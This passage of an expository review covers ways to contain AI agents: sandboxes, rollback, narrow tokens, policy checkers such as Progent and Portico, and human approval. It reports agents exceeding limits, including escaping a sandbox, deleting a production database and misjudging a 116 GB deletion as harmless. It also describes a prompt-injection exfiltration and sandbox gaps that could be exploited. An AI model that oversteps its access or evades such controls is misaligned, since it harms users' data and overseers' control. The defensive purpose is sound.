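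Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine for running hostile programs from several customers on one computer, because a flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape. For an agent that is merely aimless or mistaken, the folders shared with the host matter more, because a single command can empty a writable folder, whereas escaping through a kernel flaw usually takes deliberately designed input. This doesn't apply to an agent that tries to escape, and Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

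Anthropic uses all three methods. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files for only one session, so the agent can neither damage the user's own files nor work on them. Claude Code restricts processes on the user's machine. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach one folder the user has chosen. The agent can have read-only access to that folder, full access, or permission to write but not delete. The last option would prevent a deletion like those described earlier, though an agent that can write to a file can usually overwrite its contents.

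The virtual machine also caused problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so a failure at start-up made Cowork unusable, and Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model outside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

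A sandbox limits only the parts of the agent that run inside it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file and web tools. A sandbox rule against reading a file therefore doesn't stop the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. Hooks, commands that run automatically at certain events, also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a stand-alone version of the process sandbox.

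### Snapshots and rollback

A sandbox can also make file changes reversible. A snapshot records the state of a set of files at one moment, and a rollback restores it. Copying every file would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write, which leaves the originals untouched and stores only the changes in a separate layer.

Sandlock intercepts the system calls that change files. When a program edits a file, the new version goes into a separate layer, and later reads combine that layer with the original files. A deleted file disappears from the program's view, but the original is still there. When the program ends, the operator can commit the changes to the real files, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry-run mode shows what would change.

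With a workspace like this, the user who lost 116 GB to Claude Code could have discarded the deletion, but only if someone noticed it before committing the changes. The agent concluded that nothing was wrong, so a system that relied on its judgment would have committed the deletion. Rolling back also removes good changes made since the snapshot, so an operator who takes hourly snapshots can lose up to an hour of useful work.

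The snapshot has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, unlike the backups PocketOS kept with its database. Codex avoids a similar problem by making the version history read-only, so a bad command can't erase earlier versions along with the current files. OpenAI advises users to commit their work often, and Codex recommends automatic editing for folders under version control and read-only access for others. This is a sensible way to keep edits reversible, although version control protects only files that someone has committed.

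Rollback works only on systems that the operator controls. Sandlock captures changes to files but not what a program sends over the network. Restoring the sender's disk doesn't remove a delivered email from the recipient's computer. A payment changes the bank's records, so getting the money back requires a new transaction that the recipient or the bank has to agree to. Restoring the agent's own memory can make things worse, because the agent may lose its record of the payment and pay again.

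Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the operator commits the step that produced them. This could work for an email at the end of a task, but it is less useful when the agent needs a reply to continue, because a held request gets no reply. The PocketOS deletion was also a network request, so a snapshot of the developer's machine would not have restored the database. Blocking the hosting company's address would have prevented the deletion, but also any legitimate work on those servers.

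### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Having fewer prompts may well help with approval fatigue, since people can give each remaining one more attention.

The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the commands that no longer needed approval were harmful, or how many of the harmful ones users would have refused. In auto-allow mode, commands can change files inside the boundary without a prompt, even where the agent's file-editing tool would need one. The sandbox could therefore reduce harm outside the project while slightly increasing it inside. Settling this would require comparing harmful outcomes with and without the sandbox over many similar commands.

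### Connections to the outside

Total isolation is as impractical for a coding agent as it was for Lampson's programs, because the agent may need to download software packages, read documentation or update a shared repository. Critics of sandboxing can reasonably argue that perfect confinement makes an agent safe mainly by preventing it from doing its job.

Engineers usually respond by allowing only the connections a task needs. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network to install software, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI deletes stored secrets before the agent starts. For its own use of Codex, the company allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

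Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read private data without network access, while another uses the network but can't open the private files. Data passes between them only through a pipe, a one-way connection between programs. The limits don't control what goes through the pipe, so a stage that reads private records can still send one to a later stage that has network access.

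Each allowed service also extends what the agent can do. Claude Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's servers. In one demonstration, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now thinks of such a list as a "capability grant", since approving a domain makes every function on it available. It fixed the problem with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

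Hostnames also don't reliably show where traffic goes. Claude Code's standard proxy can't read encrypted traffic, so it relies on the hostname the program supplies. A program may be able to name an approved site but reach a different one behind the same provider, which is called domain fronting. An aimless agent is unlikely to do this by accident, but it can easily misuse an approved service through ordinary requests.

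Sandlock can restrict web requests by method, host and path, so an operator could allow an agent to read records but not delete them. Such a rule works only if the service uses different methods or paths for reading and deleting. For encrypted traffic, the sandboxed program also has to trust a certificate that lets a proxy read the request.

### Harm inside the boundary

A sandbox doesn't check whether an agent's permitted actions are sensible. An agent that can write to a project can delete every file in it or put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet without breaking any rule. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly makes the user responsible for dealing with inaccurate output.

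The effect on the total risk depends on where mistakes happen. Let *p*_in be the chance per action of harm inside the boundary, *p*_out the chance of harm outside it without a sandbox, and *m* the sandbox's miss rate. If each action can cause only one of these harms, the chance with a sandbox is

$$p' = p_{\text{in}} + m\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose an agent makes ten harmful mistakes in 100,000 commands, eight inside its project and two outside. A sandbox that stops none of the inside mistakes and misses 1 in 100 of the outside ones lowers the expected number that cause harm to 8.02, a reduction of only about a fifth. This example is realistic because a competent agent's mistakes cluster around its task.

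The sandbox may still prevent most of the damage, since losing one project is usually much less serious than losing everything on the computer. Operators can reduce the remaining damage by giving the agent a copy of the project and checking its changes before accepting them. They can also keep anything irreplaceable outside the sandbox.

Files can cause harm after the command that wrote them has ended. If an agent writes a faulty script and the user later runs it outside the sandbox, the script has all the user's access. Configuration files are especially dangerous because other programs may run commands from them automatically.

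### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's security testing team treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents:

- The sandbox blocks network connections except to known destinations.
- It blocks writing to files outside the workspace.
- It blocks writing to the agent's configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace, and the user can't approve an exception through the agent.

The team also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, running the whole code editor and everything it starts in the sandbox, and using a virtual machine so that the sandbox doesn't share the host's kernel. Users should approve each exception every time, even if they have approved the same action before. The remaining recommendations are to keep secrets away from the agent and to clean up or replace the sandbox regularly so that code and private data don't accumulate.

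The list is mainly a defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For random or mistaken actions, the limit on writing probably helps most, because it prevents deletions elsewhere on the computer. Reading a private key by accident does little harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. Anthropic considers file and network limits necessary together, because an agent without network limits can send out private files, and one without file limits can change the system to gain network access.

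### Configuration errors

These limits depend on setting up the sandbox correctly. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on the user's own computer and can use email, files and other services. They found that several protections failed in practice and that safe operation required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. One agent, IronClaw, runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server. Another, NemoClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most such gaps.

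Default settings can also weaken a sandbox. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a required package is missing, the program normally shows a warning and runs commands without it. The default rules also let commands read the folders where users keep login keys. An administrator can require the sandbox and block those folders, but developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Allowing writes to a folder of programs is also risky, since an agent could replace a program that the user later runs without restrictions.

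Newly written components can also be weaker than the operating system features they rely on. Anthropic says its hypervisors and kernel-level restrictions have been dependable, and that the part that failed in the Cowork upload was a proxy it had built itself.

A safer design won't run when it can't enforce its rules. Sandlock works this way on Linux versions that lack the features it needs, and administrators can configure Claude Code to do the same. Operators can also test a boundary themselves. Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so an operator can try to write to a forbidden folder and check that the attempt fails. The same attempt should keep failing as long as the configuration doesn't change. One such test is better evidence about that folder than 10,000 harmless calls from the agent, but it doesn't show whether untested routes are blocked.

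## How permission scoping limits which actions are available

A sandbox can stop a script from deleting files elsewhere on the computer, but it can't easily stop a valid request to a hosting company from deleting a database there. Permissions can, because the hosting company refuses any request that the agent's credentials don't cover. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies should put this kind of prevention before trying to detect bad behavior. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons, so on this view nobody needs to predict or supervise the actions that credential would allow.

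### Saltzer and Schroeder's rules

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out several rules for access control in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known is least privilege. They thought its main benefit was limiting the damage from accidents and errors.

Under the rule of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses every action that nobody has explicitly allowed. If an operator instead lists dangerous commands to block and forgets one, the agent can still run it, and nobody may notice until it does damage. If the operator lists safe commands to allow and forgets one, the agent gets an error and someone soon complains.

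Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every resource. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that remember the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

Agent software often falls short of this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the agent-building toolkits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether each call's arguments are authorized before running it. Without an added check, an agent with a refund tool could refund $10,000 instead of $10.

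### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A system can keep a list of who may use each resource and check the identity of whoever asks, or it can hand out capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each specify a resource and an operation on it, such as reading the test database. Any program that presents the token gets that access. Some operating systems prevent forgery by keeping capabilities in protected memory, while web services usually rely on random strings too long to guess. A program can still find such a string and use it, as the PocketOS agent did.

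Capabilities help with the confused deputy problem, in which someone leads a program to misuse authority it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output to the billing file in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. A user could have caused the same damage by mistyping a file name.

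This could not have happened if the user had needed to hand over a capability for the output file, because the user had none for the billing file. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on Android phones, in which an app without access to the user's location gets it through the settings app. The paper shows that agents can misuse each other's authority in the same way.

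Capabilities help less when one agent holds all of them and chooses between them after reading untrusted text. A mail agent that can read the inbox and send messages might forward the inbox because an incoming email contains an instruction to do so. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose surrounding software sets its maximum permissions before the model reads anything in the repository. Any helper agents derive their permissions from that maximum. A misleading file can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes.

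### Two tokens for the same repair

Suppose an agent has to fix a company's test environment. The company has five environments with a hosting provider, including production, and the provider distinguishes four operations on each: reading, changing, deleting and managing access. An account-wide token covers all 20 combinations. A narrow token covers only two, reading and changing the test environment, and expires after an hour.

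| Harmful action | Account-wide token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the production database or its backups | Possible | Blocked |
| Copy customer records from production | Possible | Blocked |
| Create another token with wider access | Possible | Blocked |
| Delete the test environment | Possible | Blocked |
| Overwrite the test data with blanks | Possible | Possible for an hour |
| Change a setting so that faulty code passes its tests | Possible | Possible for an hour |
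| Leave behind a faulty script that someone runs later | Possible | Possible for an hour, but the script may run afterwards |

The narrow token protects production only from requests that go through the provider. If the test environment's settings contain a password for the production database, the agent can read the password and connect directly.

An agent that chose uniformly among the 20 combinations would try to delete production once in 20 calls on average. The narrow token prevents that deletion. The effect on the test environment depends on whether the software refuses the unavailable operations or hides them. If it refuses them, on average 18 calls in 20 produce an error and one in 20 changes the test environment. If it hides them, the agent changes the test environment in half of its calls on average, which is ten times as often.

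The time limit caps the number of attempts. If the agent makes a call every ten seconds, and each call has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the test data, the chance of losing the data is about 3.5% in an hour but nearly 100% in a year.

### Shields

Researchers in reinforcement learning also restrict what a learner can choose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a program called a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the learner picks one. In another version, the learner picks freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices.

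To build a shield, engineers write down a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment that covers everything relevant to the rule. An algorithm finds the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions certain to keep the agent within those states.

Suppose a tank holds 100 liters, an open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 96 liters breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank may overflow before the valve can close, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 94 liters. An ordinary permission can't do this, because it either allows or forbids opening the valve regardless of the water level.

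Even an agent that acts at random never breaks the rule if its shield is correct. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If the valve lets in 3 liters a second but the model assumes less, the tank can overflow even when the shield works as designed.

### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel do not require the agent to know exactly how its environment works. It may explore only in ways that keep its probability of getting home at or above the level the user has chosen, δ. An exploration policy π satisfies this rule if, for some return policy ρ,

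$$\sum_{M}\beta(M)\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid M,\pi)\,\Pr(\text{home}\mid s,M,\rho)\ \ge\ \delta$$

Each *M* is one way the environment might work, and β(*M*) is the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent starts from home and explores until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time. The next term is the probability that the agent is in state *s* when recalled, and the last is the probability that it gets home from there by following ρ. The sum is the agent's overall probability of getting home. The agent must have a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities it considers, so knowing that one of two routes leads home is not enough if it has no idea which.

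The rule was tested on grids of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighboring squares. An agent without the rule dropped into places it could not leave before it had seen the whole map. The rule increased the share of squares that the agent explored, because an agent that avoids getting stuck can keep exploring.

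In one example, an agent could get back from a move east for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. The agent stayed where it was when δ was 1, even though there was much more to explore in the east, but moved east when δ was low enough. Checking the exact rule is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In this example, that condition overestimated the risk of getting stranded by a factor of two.

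They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. With no safety requirement, the rover got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. With δ at 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ at 0.70 it was 35,975. The rover learned the most when it was allowed some risk, and it learned less with no safety requirement than with a very strict one.

The agent needs a lot of information beforehand. In the grid, it knew which slopes it could climb and how likely each unseen height was. The rover had height measurements taken from orbit. A coding agent has nothing comparable for a hosting company's servers, where the same delete command may be reversible through the website but not through the API.

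Returning home is also a poor test of safety if the description of the state leaves out what matters. An agent can delete a database and still return to the folder it started in. The rule prevents this only if "home" is defined to include an intact database.

### Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call an agent makes against a policy for the agent's current task. The policy is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

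In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to allow three more tools. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If no rule allows the agent to send email, any attempt to follow that instruction fails.

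Progent distinguishes changes that narrow the policy from changes that expand it. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

and otherwise requires approval. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If none exists, the change is a narrowing. The language model that proposes the changes therefore can't give the agent new permissions without approval, even if an attacker's text has misled it.

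Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would have few to approve.

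However, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically in these main tests to represent a careless user, so the 1.0% rate doesn't measure the benefit of the approval step. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which reduced the rate to 2.5% when that policy stayed fixed. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make errors when they write policies by hand and hostile text could cause an update that loosens those policies. The approval step guards against loosening only if the approver refuses bad requests. Progent also can't stop an attack or a mistake that uses only calls the task needs. If a task requires sending email, the policy may prevent the agent from emailing a stranger but not from telling Alice the wrong date.

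### MiniScope

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) build on OAuth, a common system that lets users give one application limited access to another. Each service divides its operations into scopes, such as reading email or managing a calendar. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the minimum permissions the plan needs by solving an optimization problem, without using a language model. It then prompts the user to grant any permissions the agent doesn't already have, and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

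Zhu and colleagues used invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, to compare MiniScope with language models that had to pick the permissions themselves. Commercial models found the smallest set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope made the agent at most 7% slower. They also used it to show that six real connectors between AI assistants and other services had more permissions than they needed.

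MiniScope's optimization can only choose among the scopes a service offers. If one scope covers both reading and deleting messages, an agent that needs to read them can also delete them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required user confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of user, so it still relies heavily on human approval.

### Access that outlasts its purpose

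An agent that needs a permission for five minutes may keep it for the rest of the day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, which withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions when the part of the task that needed them is over.

In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a file and has to make the corresponding change in a second file. It starts with access to the first file and its test. The second file was listed in advance as available on request, so when the agent asks for it, Portico issues a temporary capability. Once the test passes, Portico removes the capability and rejects any attempt to use it again. The agent can't keep the permission by claiming it is still working, because Portico counts only trusted events, such as a test it ran itself.

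Santos-Grueiro tested Portico on scenarios that tempted the agent to do something forbidden, and separately on coding tasks that often needed extra access.

| What the agent could use | Runs with a forbidden effect, risky scenarios | Tasks completed, coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% |
| A fixed list of tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| A coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| Portico, initial permissions only | 0% | 21% |
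| Portico, with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

The same written rules determined both what Portico blocked and what counted as forbidden, so the zeros show only that it enforced the rules, not that the rules were good. The results for completed tasks are more informative. Strict initial permissions made the agent nearly useless, and temporary permissions restored most of its ability to complete tasks.

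To measure the effect of expiry alone, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, Portico refused every time and the version without expiry allowed it every time. In six further cases, a model followed a misleading instruction to reuse an old permission for changing files, altering version history or contacting an outside server. The version without expiry carried out all six actions, and Portico carried out none.

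Withdrawing permissions can also prevent agents from finishing tasks. In 42 additional runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Portico sometimes withdrew a permission too early, and some models didn't ask for it again. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from keeping permissions minimal over a whole task. A system can check every call perfectly and still approve one that is no longer necessary.

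The benefit of hiding unavailable actions from a language model is less clear. In four of Santos-Grueiro's tasks, agents made 67 forbidden requests when Portico hid the unavailable options and 84 when the options were visible. A smaller test found the opposite, with 48 forbidden requests when the options were hidden and 39 when they were visible. Portico blocked all of these requests, whether or not the options were hidden.

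### Deciding what a task needs

These systems work only if someone can say which permissions a task requires. Ji and colleagues define the ideal as the minimal set of actions that fulfills a user's request, but say this set is "often not known in advance". An agent looking for a bug may not know which file it needs until it has opened several others.

There may also be more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their optimum is unique. For example, an agent might find a customer's address in either the sales database or the user's email. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. Least privilege doesn't determine which to grant, so someone has to judge which would do more damage if the agent misused it. MiniScope rates a scope as more sensitive if it allows more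 tools, but a scope with a single delete tool can be more dangerous than one with ten read-only tools.

Developers also have reasons to grant too many permissions. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. Users may also grant broad access to avoid interruptions. If a policy wrongly refuses one necessary call in 100, a task with 50 such calls has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal. An operator who sees this happen repeatedly may turn the policy off.

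Agents don't reliably limit their own privileges either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them picked a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, although a more limited one would have worked.

### Permissions that combine

Permissions that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android in which one app can read the user's Gmail credentials and another has internet access. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the second can leak them, which neither app could do alone. A reviewer who looks at each permission separately would miss this, and 20 permissions can form more than a million combinations.

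Some systems therefore restrict combinations. Noyan's design adds rules against holding certain permissions together. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between agents and tools, and blocks forbidden paths. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded. However, Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when outside text prompts it to, so the result doesn't show how well SEAgent handles an agent's own mistakes.

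Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a formal way to find dangerous combinations. He arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the company at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1 and so on. For actions *a* and *b* on different resources, he defines the distance

$$d(a,b)=F\cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. The distance is small within a team and larger across the company.

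One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel draws an arrow between them if their relevant actions are at least a distance θ apart. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. A company satisfies least autonomy if:

- no agent's effective autonomy includes two actions more than a distance τ apart;
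- the company's policy explicitly allows every arrow;
- no two agents connected by arrows form a forbidden combination, such as one that can approve the other's access or a pair whose reach joins areas the company wants to keep separate.

In Parisel's example, a finance agent handles wire transfers and can write to a queue of signing authorizations. An engineering agent reads the queue and can access the list of software releases. Finance and engineering belong to the same division at depth 1, and *F* is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. That is within Parisel's limit of τ = 0.5, and each agent passes on its own. But an entry in the queue authorizes access to the release list, so the pair fails. Parisel calls this collusion, although neither agent has to intend anything.

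He proves that a forbidden combination remains if the company lowers θ or considers a larger group of agents. The company therefore can't clear the warning by adding a third agent as a reviewer. It could clear the warning by raising θ, but this wouldn't change anyone's permissions.

The theory has not been tested empirically, and its distance measure does not account for what an action does. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero because both concern the same resource. An agent that can do only those two things therefore passes the individual limit, while one that can read two mildly sensitive documents in different divisions fails it, with *F* at 1.2 and a distance of 0.6. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves the severity of operations to future work, but the omission is serious for a company worried about deletions.

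### What nobody can check in general

Permissions become much harder to analyze when agents can change them. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can add or remove rights, rows and columns if certain other rights are already in the table. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else permission to read it.

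They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right, such as permission to delete, into a cell that didn't have it before. They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a table whose cells act as the memory of an arbitrary computer program, so that the right appears if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that always answered the question correctly could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible.

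People can still analyze a particular company's permissions despite the theorem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that an algorithm can always give an answer for systems in which each command makes only one elementary change. Many ordinary systems don't meet this condition, because creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes.

An algorithm also exists if no command can create new rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite. But just ten agents, ten resources and four kinds of right give 2⁴⁰⁰ tables, or about 10¹²⁰. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder found a much faster method for the take-grant model, which allows only a few fixed ways of passing on rights.

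Progent and Parisel's theory both avoid the problem by analyzing fixed sets of permissions. Progent compares the calls allowed before and after one change, and doesn't predict every later change. Parisel's analysis has to run again whenever permissions change.

The simplest solution is to stop an agent from granting permissions or creating tokens. The narrow token in the repair example allows neither, so an operator can see from the token alone that the agent will never gain the right to delete unless it finds another credential. But the agent can still overwrite all the test data, because it already has the right to do that.

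## How human approval limits which proposed actions run

An access token with narrow permissions can let an agent change test data but not production data, but it allows ruinous changes to the test data as well as useful ones. A person who sees a change before it happens can tell which kind it is. Advocates of human approval think that no set of rules written beforehand will cover every situation an agent may encounter, so someone has to decide on consequential actions as they come up.

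*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) argues that some decisions, such as a large and irreversible payment, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices only when it is too late for a refund. Almost any user would refuse the purchase if asked to approve it, though few would think to write a rule against it beforehand.

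Shavit and colleagues also anticipated approval fatigue, warning that hurried reviewers could become a "rubber stamp".

### Designing an approval step

Designers first have to choose which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can edit files in the user's project folders and read logs without approval. Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder always needs approval, because a change to the agent's own configuration could loosen its permissions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope of the task. Whether an action needs confirmation shouldn't depend on the agent's own judgment. The PocketOS agent misidentified what it was deleting as part of a test environment, so it might not have requested approval, but a rule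 covering every deletion would have stopped it.

The reviewer also has to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

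If the agent describes its own request, the misunderstanding that led to the action can also make the description look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends filling in the tool, file and recipient in the approval request from a separate record of what the agent has done. The system should check again if any of these change after the person approves.

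Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve a single action or give broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. Broader permission saves time but can cover more than the user intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the people using Claude Code on the command line had created a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, and a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

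The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. If it waits, an overnight task may stay stuck at its first request. If it refuses the action, the agent can try something else. If it treats silence as consent, approval offers no protection whenever the user is away. Shavit and colleagues suggest making agents "time out" periodically until a person reauthorizes them, so that an agent nobody is watching eventually stops.

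### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These include many systems for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

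The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, a company might comply by having someone monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

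### Learning when to ask

An approval step would be less of a burden if the agent could learn from the answers and gradually stop asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, investigate when this is safe. At each step *t*, their agent faces a situation *x*ₜ. It either chooses an action *y*ₜ itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Over *T* steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore a product:

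$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

This is the earlier calculation, (1 − *p*)^*n*, except that *p* can change at every step. The agent tries to maximize the resulting product, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the same situations minus its own.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that these answers carry over to similar situations. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then for some constant *L*,

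$$|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation *x*′ adds only a small risk, at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, the agent's worst-case expected regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. The agent is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

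An example with invented numbers shows why. Each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two possible actions is completely safe. The safe action varies at random between sections, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. The other action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, with an average risk of one in 40,000.

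Suppose the agent takes a million steps, spread evenly along the line, and asks 1,000 questions. It then knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{40{,}000}\right)^{450{,}000}\approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

This agent could have been safe by asking once in each section, which would have taken 10,000 questions. But the theorem is about the worst case, and for any agent that asks less often over time, some line has enough sections to make it fail. Although smaller sections also make each mistake less dangerous, the mistakes still add up to a near certainty of catastrophe as long as there are far more steps than sections.

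The agent's prospects are much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that the agent can learn. For instance, the mentor might take one action below some threshold and the other above it. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's. The set must also be simple enough for ordinary learning to succeed when catastrophes aren't possible. They measure that simplicity with the VC and Littlestone dimensions, which are standard in learning theory.

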